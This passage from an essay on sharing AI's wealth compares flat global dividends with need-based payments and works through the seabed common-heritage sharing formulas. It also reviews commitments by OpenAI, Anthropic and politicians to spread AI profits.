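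The philosopher Joseph Heath objects that Pogge's levy could hurt poor countries that have few resources of their own, for instance by making imported oil more expensive. An AI venture could avoid most of this problem by paying the dividend out of profits it has already made, instead of adding a charge to each sale.

### What $100 is worth

Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which means that a 10% raise does the same amount of good at any income. Suppose the farmer lives on $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, and the banker on $150 a day, or $54,750 a year. A payment of $100 a year raises the farmer's income by about 9% and the banker's by about 0.2%. Their gains in well-being are:

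farmer: ln(1,195 ÷ 1,095) = 0.0874

banker: ln(54,850 ÷ 54,750) = 0.0018

The $100 therefore does about 48 times as much good for the farmer. The banker would need $5,000 to gain as much as she does.

This result depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If an extra dollar were worth the same to everyone, the ratio would be 1. The *Green Book*, the British Treasury's manual for assessing public spending, assumes that this value falls slightly faster than a logarithm implies, which would put the ratio for a small payment at about 160. The Priority View would raise the ratio further because it also gives more moral weight to each unit of well-being that goes to someone worse off.

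The farmer's $3 a day is in purchasing-power dollars, which the World Bank uses to measure extreme poverty. These adjust for local prices, so she can buy roughly what $3 would buy in the United States. But the venture would pay its dividend in ordinary dollars, which she would change into local currency. If prices in her country were 40% of American prices, her income in ordinary dollars would be $1.20 a day, or $438 a year. The $100 would then raise it by 23%, and would do more than a hundred times as much good for her as for the banker.

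Purchasing-power figures can also make poor people look better off than they are. Pogge points out in *Freedom from Poverty As a Human Right* that the poor spend most of their money on basic foods, which are cheaper in poor countries but not by as much as the conversion suggests. The farmer may therefore buy less food than an American could with $3. Her $100 would still be a 23% raise, because she spends it at the same prices as the rest of her income, but her starting standard of living would be lower than the official figure implies.

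### The case for paying everyone the same

The arguments so far suggest that a flat share is a rather wasteful way to help people. Its defenders mostly reply that payments aimed at the poor work worse in practice than on paper. Marx et al. (2016) list the usual complaints about such payments: they are complicated and expensive to administer, intrusive income tests create a stigma that stops some people from claiming, and they distort decisions about work and family. A fund that pays everyone the same does not need income tests.

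The complaint about administration is especially strong in poor countries, where many people work without payslips or tax records. Governments there often have to guess a household's income from its size, the material of its roof and similar details. In *A Poor Means Test?* (2018), Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle tested such formulas on data from nine African countries. The formulas excluded many people who weren't poor, but also many who were, and a basic income for everyone reduced poverty as much or nearly as much.

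That is good evidence for paying everyone in a poor district the same, but much weaker evidence for including Zurich, because no means test is needed to know that Switzerland is rich. A formula drawn up for the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, adjusts countries' shares for average income, and a venture could do the same. This would overpay rich people in poor countries and miss poor people in richer ones, but nobody would have to answer questions about their earnings. It would also largely remove the stigma, since people in a district where everyone gets the payment don't have to prove that they are poor.

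The effect on work is a more serious problem. Suppose the fund pays $480 a year to everyone below $3 a day and nothing to anyone above it. A farmer just under the line could lose the whole $480 by earning a few dollars more. If the fund instead withdrew 50 cents of the payment for each extra dollar she earned, earning $100 more would leave her only $50 better off. A flat dividend would not shrink as she earned more. National basic incomes usually need higher taxes on wages, which also discourage work, but a dividend from an AI venture's profits doesn't need them.

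### Would rich countries' voters support it?

Some people defend universal payments on political grounds. A Swiss or American voter who receives a dividend may defend the fund when politicians want to cut it, so the poor could end up with more money than a fund aimed only at them would provide, even though they get a smaller share. Social scientists call the national version of this idea the paradox of redistribution. In *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), Korpi and Palme argued that the amount available for redistribution isn't fixed, and that countries tend to spend less when they target benefits more narrowly at the poor. Workers just above the poverty line pay for such programmes and get nothing back, so they have little reason to ally with people below it.

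This helps the flat dividend less than it seems to, because Palme and Korpi also argued against flat-rate benefits. They favoured benefits that rise with a person's earnings, partly because a small flat payment gives the middle class little to defend. By their reasoning, the banker probably won't campaign to protect $48 a year.

Later studies have also weakened the original finding. Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist reported in *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited* (2013) that the link between targeting and low redistribution had become very weak, and that, if anything, countries that targeted more now redistributed more. Brady and Bostic (2014), in *Paradoxes of social policy*, looked at a wider range of countries and found less poverty where benefits were universal, but they didn't find more poverty or smaller welfare budgets where benefits were aimed at people on low incomes. One part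 of the paradox held up, since support for redistribution was lower in countries with more targeting. Sirsch, in *Redistribution in the Age of Globalization*, raises the possibility that globalisation has changed the politics of the welfare state since Palme and Korpi wrote.

Applying any of this to the whole world raises a bigger problem. Malawian farmers can't vote in American elections, so they can't form an electoral coalition with American workers. Americans would also have a lot to lose. If MacAskill's venture were worth $10 trillion, their 52% would be worth about $14,900 per American, before subtracting what they paid for it, while an equal share would be worth about $1,200. American voters who compare these figures are unlikely to see the dividend as a gift. The political defence is more plausible if the venture sets up the dividend early, when nobody knows what the shares will be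 worth.

### Is it ownership or aid?

Defenders of the flat share also care about what the payment means, since an owner doesn't have to look needy or thank anybody. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share AI's gains, proposes a global dividend as something people can claim rather than as charity. Its grounds are much like those of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's "global tree of knowledge" argument.

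This is an attractive idea, but it doesn't show that the payments should be equal. Equal dividends would follow if everyone already owned an identical share. The question is whether everyone should. In Pogge's proposal the poor own a stake too, and they receive the proceeds because they need them. A payment based on need can also be a right rather than charity. In a country with a decent welfare system, a disabled person has a legal right to a pension, and her neighbours don't feel cheated that they can't claim one.

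The public may not think ownership requires equal payments. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project's online survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, found that 55% preferred giving more to fewer people in need when the budget was limited. The survey wasn't designed to be representative.

### A flat dividend can still redistribute

Critics sometimes object that a payment to everyone can't reduce inequality because the rich get it as well. That overlooks where the money comes from. Suppose governments put a 10% levy on $4 trillion of annual AI profits and divide the $400 billion among 8.3 billion people. Each person gets about $48. What someone gains or loses overall is:

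net gain = 10% × (average AI profits per person − own AI profits)

AI profits average about $480 per person a year. Anyone whose own AI profits are below that would gain, including the very large number of people who own no shares. A shareholder with $10,000 of AI profits would pay $1,000 and get $48 back, a net loss of $952. A farmer who owns no shares would gain the full $48.

A levy on AI owners that funds a flat dividend redistributes from them to everyone else. Equal ownership of the venture has the same effect, compared with a world in which a few investors own it. But the dividend does nothing about the gap between a Swiss bank clerk and a farmer when neither owns AI shares, because the levy takes nothing from the clerk and he receives as much as the farmer.

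### Combining the two

A venture could combine both rules by paying everyone the same amount from one tranche and paying the poorest from another. The table shows what would happen to the $400 billion if the fund could identify the poorest tenth of humanity perfectly, with incomes taken at face value.

| Rule | Person on $3 a day | Person on $150 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount for everyone | $48 (4.4% of income) | $48 (0.09%) |
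| Half to everyone, half to the poorest tenth | $265 (24%) | $24 (0.04%) |
| Everything to the poorest tenth | $482 (44%) | $0 |

Under the logarithmic assumption, the half-and-half rule gives the poorest person about 60% of the gain in well-being she would get if the poorest tenth received everything. Everyone on Earth still gets a share, and the rule costs the banker only $24. Someone who values universal ownership mainly as a symbol of equal status should find this a good compromise.

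Another possibility is to pay everyone the same and let governments tax the payment back from the rich. This works well within one country but not across borders. If Switzerland taxed back a banker's payment, its treasury would keep the money, and none would reach Malawi unless Switzerland sent it.

Yelizarova suggests beginning with a rising income floor for the poorest communities and extending it to everyone as the money grows. If the fund had only $40 billion a year at first, it could pay everyone $4.80, which might hardly cover the cost of sending it. Or it could pay $48 to each person in the poorest tenth, then pay everyone that amount once it had $400 billion a year. She thinks starting small would also build the payment system and public trust that a larger scheme needs.

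If payments started with the poorest, the founders would have to decide whether people who joined later should get back pay. With back pay, the poor would receive their money earlier but not more of it overall. Without it, the poorest would receive more in total, by design, because they would have been paid for more years. Either way, voters in rich countries would wait longest for any return, which could make it harder for the dividend to win their support.

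The order of payment could become harder to defend if AI destroys jobs quickly. Yelizarova also mentions directing early payments to the people most exposed to the disruption, who won't always be the poorest. The Seattle programmer might need help with her rent years before the fund reached her country, while the farmer, whose work AI had barely affected, would already be receiving her $48.

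## What does the law of common heritage say about who benefits?

Diplomats have argued since the 1960s about how to share the deep seabed and whether poor countries should get more of it. International law treats the seabed as the common heritage of mankind, which means that it belongs to humanity as a whole, nobody may appropriate it, and those who use it must do so for everyone's benefit. This law comes closer than any other to giving every person a stake in something valuable, so it is the natural precedent for an equal stake in AI.

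### From Pardo's speech to a treaty

On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed to a committee of the General Assembly that an international agency hold the seabed beyond national waters as trustee for all countries. Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper and cobalt lie on parts of the seabed, and Pardo feared that the most technically advanced countries would divide it among themselves and put weapons on it. He expected the agency to take in about $6 billion a year by 1975. The idea began as common ownership with unequal payments, because Malta proposed to spend the net proceeds mainly on the development of poor countries.

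In December 1970, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 2749 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The resolution declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind and called for a treaty to govern it. That treaty became Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which negotiators finished in 1982 and which came into force in 1994. Part XI created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to license and regulate mining.

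Pardo's revenue forecast was far too optimistic. Almost sixty years later, the Authority had not approved any contracts for commercial extraction, according to Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against deep-sea mining. The rules for sharing the money are therefore still untested.

### Who owns the seabed, and who gets the money?

Under Article 136 of the Convention, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area") and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. Article 137 forbids any state, company or person from claiming or appropriating any part of the Area. It vests all rights to the resources in mankind as a whole, with the Authority acting on mankind's behalf.

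Article 140 requires activities in the Area to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who have not yet attained self-government. The Authority must also provide for the "equitable sharing" of financial and other economic benefits, "through any appropriate mechanism, on a non-discriminatory basis". Under Article 160(2)(f), the Council, a body of 36 member states, recommends the sharing rules, and the Assembly, where each member state has one vote, approves them or sends them back.

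Under these texts mankind is the owner, but only representatives of states decide what happens to the money, and states are expected to receive it. Resolution 2749 refers to equitable sharing "by States". Article 82, which covers separate revenue from oil, gas and minerals on the outer continental shelf, requires the Authority to distribute it to the states that have joined the Convention. The International Seabed Authority's policy brief *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) likewise treats member states as the eligible beneficiaries of mining revenue, on the ground that they collectively represent humanity.

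The states that would receive payments don't represent all of mankind. The United States has never joined the Convention, so about 350 million people belong to the mankind that owns the seabed but not to a country that would be paid. Article 140 singles out people in territories that aren't independent for consideration, but only states can join. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining*, a technical study behind the policy brief, it is hard to see how the Authority could make sure that money reached them. There is also no guarantee, according to the study, that governments would spend their shares on their people.

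Article 140 doesn't strictly require this. It doesn't specify who receives the mining money, and a dividend paid to each living person could count as an "appropriate mechanism". But nobody has a legal right to such a dividend under the Convention, and a farmer in Malawi who wanted her share of the common heritage would have to ask her government.

The standard for dividing the money is "equitable", which lawyers don't use to mean "equal". In 1969, in a dispute over dividing the North Sea's continental shelf, the International Court of Justice remarked that "equity does not necessarily imply equality". The Convention's drafters used "equal" when they meant it, for example when they gave ships from landlocked countries treatment equal to that of other foreign ships in port. In Article 140 they chose "equitable" and told the Authority whose needs to consider in particular.

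A per-capita key favours developing countries compared with a key based on investment or national income, because most people live in developing countries. But under a per-capita key a Norwegian counts for exactly as much as a Malawian, which makes it hard to say that anyone's needs have received particular consideration. The Assembly could probably lawfully adopt an equal share per person, but the text points towards a rule more generous to the poor.

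### What rich countries changed in 1994

Most industrialised countries refused to join the Convention as it stood in 1982. They objected mainly to provisions that would have made them share the business of mining as well as its proceeds. The Authority was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and member states would have had to help pay for its first mine. The Convention also limited how much metal private miners could produce, and could have forced them to pass on their technology.

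An Implementation Agreement in 1994 removed or weakened all of these provisions. States no longer have to fund the Enterprise, and the duty to transfer technology and the production limits have lapsed. The original text had also envisaged compensating developing countries whose own mines lost business to seabed mining. The Agreement turned this into an assistance fund. The Authority can set money aside for the fund only from miners' payments and voluntary contributions, and only after covering its own running costs.

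The Agreement left Articles 136, 137 and 140 unchanged, but it created a fifteen-member Finance Committee to draft the sharing rules. The Committee decides questions of substance by consensus, and the five largest contributors to the Authority's budget are guaranteed seats until the Authority can cover its costs from mining revenue. A few rich countries can therefore hold up any formula they dislike.

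This history is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write strong language about humanity into an AI treaty. The powerful countries accepted the declaration that the seabed belongs to mankind, and the General Assembly passed it without a vote against. But those countries bargained hard and successfully over who would run the mines and get the technology.

### The Moon Agreement

Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement also calls the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. It commits the parties to set up an international regime when mining is about to become feasible. One of that regime's purposes is an "equitable sharing by all States Parties" in the benefits. The sharing must give special consideration to the interests and needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that contributed, directly or indirectly, to exploring the Moon.

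Article 140 doesn't give contributors that special mention. Under the Moon Agreement, a country could argue for a larger share because it is poor or because it built the rockets, and the text has no rule for weighing one claim against the other. The dispute over AI is similar, since the Malawian farmer would appeal to need and American investors to contribution. The two treaties were written within a few years of each other and both call for equitable sharing among states, but they differ on what makes a share equitable. This is a reason to doubt that "common heritage" names one fixed principle of distribution.

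Fewer than twenty countries have joined the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

### Turning "equitable" into a formula

The Authority has done more than any other body to quantify this language. Its technical study, written mainly by the economist Dale Squires and Michael Lodge, then the Authority's secretary-general, distinguishes two reasons for sharing. One is joint ownership, which the study associates with Aristotle's principle of dividing goods in proportion to people's claims. Since everyone has the same claim to the common heritage, joint ownership suggests equal shares per person. The other is redistribution from richer to poorer states, which comes from Article 140's emphasis on developing countries. The study starts from equal claims and then adjusts them for income.

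The study's original formula has this general form:

country's share = P × (A ÷ Y)^η ÷ total

A country's share is P × (A ÷ Y)^η, divided by the sum of that quantity over all member states so that the shares add up to 100%. P is the country's fraction of the member states' total population, Y is its income per head, A is the average income per head across countries, and η (eta) sets how strongly the formula favours poorer countries.

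If η is 0, the income term equals 1 for every country, so each country's share equals its share of the population. This is the pure per-capita key. If η is 1, the payment per person is inversely proportional to income, so a country half as rich as another gets twice as much per person.

The policy brief's figures for India and China show what a power of 1 does. Between them the two countries have a little over 40% of the member states' population, and their populations in the data are nearly the same size, but China's income per head is almost five times India's. With an average income of $14,359, the figure in the technical study, the calculation is:

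India: 20.51 × (14,359 ÷ 1,916) = 153.7

China: 21.23 × (14,359 ÷ 9,320) = 32.7

The shares in the policy brief imply a total of about 554 across all 167 countries. India therefore gets 153.7 ÷ 554, or 27.7%, and China gets 5.9%. The choice of average doesn't affect these shares, because it scales every country's figure and the total by the same factor.

Under the original formula, India has 20.5% of the population but gets 27.7% of the money. This worried the Finance Committee less on principle than because a few countries took so much while most got almost nothing. In response, the study added two variants. One keeps the original formula but sets a minimum and a maximum share. The other, called the geometric mean formula, takes the square root of each country's figure before adding them up. Square roots shrink large numbers much more than small ones, so India and China get smaller shares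 and small countries get larger ones.

| Rule | India's share | China's share | Payment per Indian for each $1 per Chinese person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-capita key (η = 0) | 20.51% | 21.23% | $1.00 |
| Original formula (η = 1) | 27.72% | 5.90% | $4.86 |
| Geometric mean formula (η = 1) | 7.23% | 3.34% | $2.24 |

The policy brief reports that the geometric mean formula gives the most equal distribution and the highest global social welfare. But its chart of inequality compares the amounts that go to states. On that measure, paying every person on Earth the same amount would look grossly unequal, because India's government would receive more than 100,000 times as much as Tuvalu's. The formula's square root reduces inequality between states by increasing inequality between people. If the Authority shared out $100 million, Tuvalu would get $12,500, or about $1.30 per person, and India would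 get $7.2 million, or half a cent per person. Need can't explain the difference, because Tuvalu's income per head is nearly three times India's in the same data. A venture that claims to treat all persons as equals should avoid this formula.

The original formula is much easier to defend, though it also has odd results. Somalia has 0.22% of the member states' population but would get 5.41% of the money, almost as much as China, because its recorded income is $107 per head. Economists can't measure the income of a country at war very precisely. If Somalia's true income were twice as high, its share should be roughly half as large, and the difference on $100 million would be many times Tuvalu's entire annual payment. Population counts can also be wrong, but rarely by a factor of two.

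### Where the power of 1 comes from

The choice of η decides how much the poor get. The study set it to 1 based on a view of fairness inferred from how the UN General Assembly divides the cost of the UN's budget among countries, rather than by asking governments what they wanted. It treats each country's contribution as an income tax and assumes that the tax is meant to reduce every taxpayer's well-being by the same amount. If all countries paid the same percentage of their income, this assumption would imply an η of exactly 1, and the estimate from the actual contributions was also 1.

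A power of 1 fits the logarithmic assumption about income and well-being, and a supporter of Parfit's Priority View would choose a higher power. The policy brief reports that more countries lose than gain when the power rises from 1 to 2, because the money is concentrated on the very poorest.

The paper favors the UN method because governments agreed on those contributions without thinking about seabed mining, and so had no reason to skew them in their own favor. This is a sensible way to avoid self-serving answers. But how people split a bill is weak evidence of how they think an inheritance should be divided. Four siblings may agree that the richest should pay most for their parents' care and still each expect a quarter of the house. Likewise, a government that accepts income-based dues at the UN hasn't conceded that its own people have a smaller claim to the common heritage than other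 people do.

### What comes out before anyone is paid

Only net revenue can be shared. Under the Convention, the Authority's income goes first to its running costs and then to the assistance fund for land-based mining countries. The study also raises the possibility of repaying member states the $144 million they spent on the Authority between 1998 and 2020. It treats them as the original investors and raises the concern that countries joining late would otherwise get a free ride. This is much like sharing only a windfall, except that here governments put up the money, and the claim to repayment is the study's own suggestion, not part of the treaty.

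The first payments would be very small. On $100 million of net revenue, the original formula would give India about 2 cents per person and China less than half a cent. A UN report warned in 1971 that paying all governments directly would split the money into sums too small to matter. In research published by Greenpeace, the legal scholar Harvey Mpoto Bombaka and the economist Ben Tippet concluded that the Authority's proposals would leave developing countries with token payments. Greenpeace wants the mining stopped, but the per-person figures support this conclusion.

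The main alternative is a common fund. The study describes a Seabed Sustainability Fund that would pay for deep-sea research, training and conservation, and some delegations wanted it to cover climate change and infectious diseases too. The case for a fund is that governments might waste small cash payments, that no single country has enough reason to pay for knowledge that benefits all, and that a fund can save something for people not yet born. The case against it is that someone has to choose and supervise the projects, which costs money and gives power to whoever does the choosing. The study argues that everyone benefits equally from scientific knowledge because one person's use of it leaves as much for others. But even with equal access, countries with oceanographic institutes would get much more out of a map of the seabed than countries without them.

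### The position in late 2026

The International Seabed Authority has not adopted a formula for sharing the benefits. Its *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) describes the committee's discussion of a consultant's report on a Common Heritage Fund, which nine countries, including Nepal, Austria and Singapore, first proposed during the negotiations over the Convention. The committee did not decide whether to distribute money through such a fund directly or indirectly, or whether to set conditions on how recipient states could spend it. It chose to build on draft regulations from its 2024 session and asked for a mandate to continue.

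The same report recommends a budget of about $30.7 million for the Authority for 2027 and 2028 together. Mining would have to bring in more than $15 million a year, on top of the assistance fund, before there was anything to divide.

Some mining may also happen outside the system, and a rule for sharing everything equitably achieves much less if the country with the most to contribute can opt out. The United States passed its own law for licensing seabed miners in 1980, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been exploring under contracts with the Authority, applied within days. A company that mined under American law would owe the Authority nothing. Article 137 forbids states to recognise any claim to the Area's minerals acquired outside the Convention, and most governments regard such mining as unlawful.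 The United States replies that it never accepted the Convention's rules and that its companies are free to mine the high seas, just as they are free to fish there.

### Could AI be common heritage?

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, the lawyers Khong and Mon (2023) propose giving common heritage status to the basic components of AI. They want to treat those components as an intellectual commons and free certain AI technologies from intellectual property protection, so that more people can experiment with them and build useful applications. They discuss open-access publishing and open data licences as ways to do this.

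Khong and Mon's proposal to let anyone use AI components for free is nearly the opposite of what the Seabed Authority does. The Authority grants miners exclusive rights to particular sites and charges them for those rights, which is where the money to share would come from. Free components would produce no revenue to pay out. The proposal would spread the use of AI but leave ownership of its profits largely to whoever built the best products with those components. Supporters of per-person equity therefore need the seabed version of common heritage.

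The seabed comparison is imperfect because people make AI, while nobody made the minerals on the ocean floor. Legally, this difference matters less than it seems to, because states have already recognised man-made things as belonging in some sense to everyone. The 1972 World Heritage Convention covers temples and old city centres as well as reefs. But it leaves existing property rights unchanged and creates a shared duty to protect the sites. Egypt, for example, doesn't share ticket sales from the pyramids with every other country. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome likewise called the genome the heritage of humanity only "in a symbolic sense". When states have extended the idea of common heritage to things that have owners or makers, they have dropped the claim to a share of the money.

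Existing ownership is the more serious difference. Article 137 could forbid anyone to appropriate the Area because hardly anyone had tried to, though the few companies and governments that had spent heavily on exploration received priority for their sites in 1982. The Convention also lets miners own the minerals they bring up, provided they pay what they owe. AI companies already hold their chips, model weights and patents under national law, inside national borders. Declaring these the common heritage of mankind would take property from its owners, and governments that did so would face claims for compensation. Under the seabed model, the companies would keep what they build and pay humanity something closer to a royalty than to equity.

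There is also no AI treaty of this kind and little sign of one. In Shanghai in July 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that a technology that will shape humanity's future must be shaped by all of humanity. According to UN News' *Guterres*, he also promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. He was calling for every nation to have a say and for help for countries that lack computing power and expertise, neither of which would give anyone a legal share in AI. The seabed wasn't common heritage by nature either. It gained that status because Pardo proposed it and governments agreed, so the lack of a treaty shows that AI isn't common heritage now but doesn't rule out that status in the future.

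The analogy is strongest for a venture that states create and protect from competition. The exclusive permission to train the most advanced models would have no earlier owner, like a new radio licence or the Area itself. States could vest it in mankind and charge the project for using it, as the Authority is to charge for seabed sites. The precedent would then support a claim by all peoples, including those who contributed nothing, to part of the returns after costs. It would also show that a sharing formula based on population and income can be calculated from published statistics.

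The law of common heritage would not support equal amounts per person. Suppose the venture's founders set aside $500 billion of equity and divided it among the Seabed Authority's members. That is the size of the population-based part of William MacAskill's reserved tranche if the whole project is worth $10 trillion. On the policy brief's figures, a per-capita formula would give India about $103 billion and China about $106 billion, while the Authority's original formula would give India $139 billion and China $30 billion. China would receive about $77 billion more under the per-capita formula, so it would have reason to insist on it.

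The seabed negotiators could postpone that argument because there was no money to divide, and they are still having it. An AI venture could earn large profits within a few years, so its members would need to agree on the exponent in the formula, not just the word "equitable", before they signed.

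## What have companies and governments promised when they say AI should benefit everyone?

No treaty gives anyone a share in AI, so people who want one have to look at what companies and politicians have promised. Many of those promises cover the whole world, such as OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That mission doesn't specify what each person would get. It could mean that AI leaves nobody worse off, that it does a great deal of good in total, that everyone can use it, or that everyone owns part of it.

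Suppose AI adds $8.3 trillion a year to the world's income, or $1,000 per person. If the promise is only to leave nobody worse off, shareholders could keep all of it as long as nobody else's income fell. If the promise is to do a lot of good in total, shareholders could gain $12.3 trillion while workers lost $4 trillion. If the promise is access for everyone, each person must be able to use a good AI system but need not receive any of the profits. Each person has a right to some of the money only if everyone owns a stake.

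A stake doesn't guarantee the other benefits. A programmer who loses her job to AI and receives a $48 dividend is much worse off, even though she is an owner. A farmer with shares but no electricity can't use the product.

### What OpenAI's words commit it to

OpenAI came closest to promising equality in its first years. Fortune (2026) found that in 2016 and 2017, the mission statements in OpenAI's filings included the goal of making AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The company's 2018 charter instead promised "broadly distributed benefits". Benefits can be distributed broadly but unevenly, for instance if everyone gets something but some people get a thousand times more than others.

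The charter's references to "all of humanity" and "the benefit of all" suggest that each person should gain, rather than merely be no worse off, but they don't suggest that each person should own anything. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. In that case the profits would belong to another company, so the mission can't require OpenAI to divide its profits among humanity.

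In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were more specific. In *Built for broad benefit*, they set the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI", which is clearly a promise of access. They also wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", but an opportunity for a share is less than a share and would not satisfy Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim.

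Access could still be worth more than ownership. An AI subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, five times the $48 that an equal share of a $10 trillion venture might pay. AI is also easier to deliver than cash, at least to people with phones, and a model that gives good medical advice might help the farmer more than the money would. But the company can raise the price, limit use, or withdraw from a country, and the farmer can't use her access to buy food.

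Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, and the history of rural electricity is a good argument for ownership. Most American farms still had no power in the mid-1930s because private utilities saw little profit in serving them. Federal loans then helped farmers set up customer-owned cooperatives, which built many of the lines, so those farmers got access partly by becoming owners.

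OpenAI has also become less specific about its own obligations. According to Index.vn, which compared the company's 2018 charter with its 2026 principles, OpenAI replaced many of its commitments with suggestions for the whole industry, and it now recommends that governments consider new economic structures. Governments' global promises are mostly about access too. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution that encourages countries to help developing nations use AI.

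### Who could enforce the promises?

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. For example, a trustee owes this duty to the children whose inheritance he manages, and they can sue him if he spends it on himself. OpenAI wrote in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but the charter is a statement of principles, and the farmer would have no contract to enforce in court.

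OpenAI's origin as a nonprofit provides a stronger legal argument. When the company planned to restructure, critics argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that its founders had given it a legally enforceable duty to favour the public's interests over investors'. In the United States, state attorneys general normally enforce a charity's duties, and members of the public usually can't. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the company was working with the attorneys general of California and Delaware on its plans.

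OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company when the restructuring ended in October 2025. It also received shares worth about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). That is about $16 for each person on Earth, but individuals don't own those shares, and the foundation decides which causes to support. An attorney general could probably stop it from giving the money to investors, but couldn't make it choose one cause over another.

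OpenAI's for-profit part and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are both public benefit corporations, companies that must pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November before its planned stock market listing, describes the company's legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

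Only stockholders can sue to enforce that balance under Delaware law. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $74 a share, the middle of Anthropic's expected price range, $2 million would buy about 27,000 shares. Directors have no duty to the farmer just because the company's purpose would benefit her.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. The trustees could replace directors who neglected humanity's interests, but the public has no say in who the trustees are. The trust gives the company a reason to take its purpose seriously, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a right to money.

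### Early proposals for a stake

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, an enforceable contract in which an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. In their illustrative schedule, a company would owe 1% of any annual profits between 0.1% and 1% of the world's total output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

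World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. A company with annual profits of $200 billion would therefore owe 1% of the $80 billion above the first threshold, which is $800 million, or 10 cents per person on Earth. A company with $2 trillion in profits would owe about $171 billion, or $21 per person. Companies would owe little on the profits they make today, which was part of the schedule's appeal. A company that thinks it unlikely to earn trillions gives up little by signing early, but it would be bound by the contract if it did earn them. O'Keefe and colleagues left open who should receive the money. No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed the clause.

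Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund that would distribute shares and cash to all American citizens over 18. Every year, large companies would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. If companies paid the tax by issuing new shares, their existing owners would give up about 22% of each company over ten years and half over 28 years.

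In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman suggested "universal basic compute". Everyone would receive a slice of the computing power that runs a future AI model. They could use it, resell it or donate it to something like cancer research, so the idea combines access with a kind of ownership. But the value of a slice would be hard to predict, because chips wear out, new models replace old ones, and the price of computing might fall if billions of people sold their slices at once. Altman later proposed a global version in which part of the world's AI output would be divided equally among all people. He did not specify who would pay for the data centres in either version.

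### The proposals of 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. According to *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the stake would extend across companies more broadly and the returns could go directly to people. The proposal is a recommendation to government, and OpenAI hasn't promised to put a particular number of its own shares into such a fund.

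In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A federal fund would hold the shares, vote them, and use its returns first for direct payments to Americans and later for health care, education and housing.

The size of the public's stake under Sanders's proposal depends on how many new shares the companies issue. If a company with 100 million shares issued another 50 million to the fund, the public would own a third of the company. To give the public half, it would have to issue 100 million new shares, which would halve each existing shareholder's percentage. The levy is still a proposal, and although it would be binding if Congress passed it, opponents would probably challenge it in court.

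Altman has also proposed a 5% stake for the US government, and he has talked with lawmakers from both parties about sharing AI companies' equity. A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company would be worth $50 billion, or about $143 per American. Americans would receive money from government-held shares only if Congress decided to pay it out.

The most definite corporate commitment so far came from Anthropic in October 2026. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had not disclosed when it announced the fund.

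That rule could produce very different results depending on how the steps are measured. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and Anthropic grows to $10 trillion. If each step is 50% of the baseline, or $500 billion, the company will have passed 18 steps and the stake could reach 41%. If each step is 50% more than the one before, the company will have passed five steps and the stake could reach 15%, which is worth $2.6 trillion less. The board could also decide to add nothing.

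It's not clear who would benefit from Anthropic's fund. The company mentions large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", perhaps including workers who lose out because of AI. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so unlike a charitable foundation, it doesn't have to pay out at least 5% of its assets a year. This structure allows some payments to individuals that a charity couldn't make, but it also lets Anthropic keep control. The public gains only when the fund donates its Anthropic shares, or sells them and spends the money.

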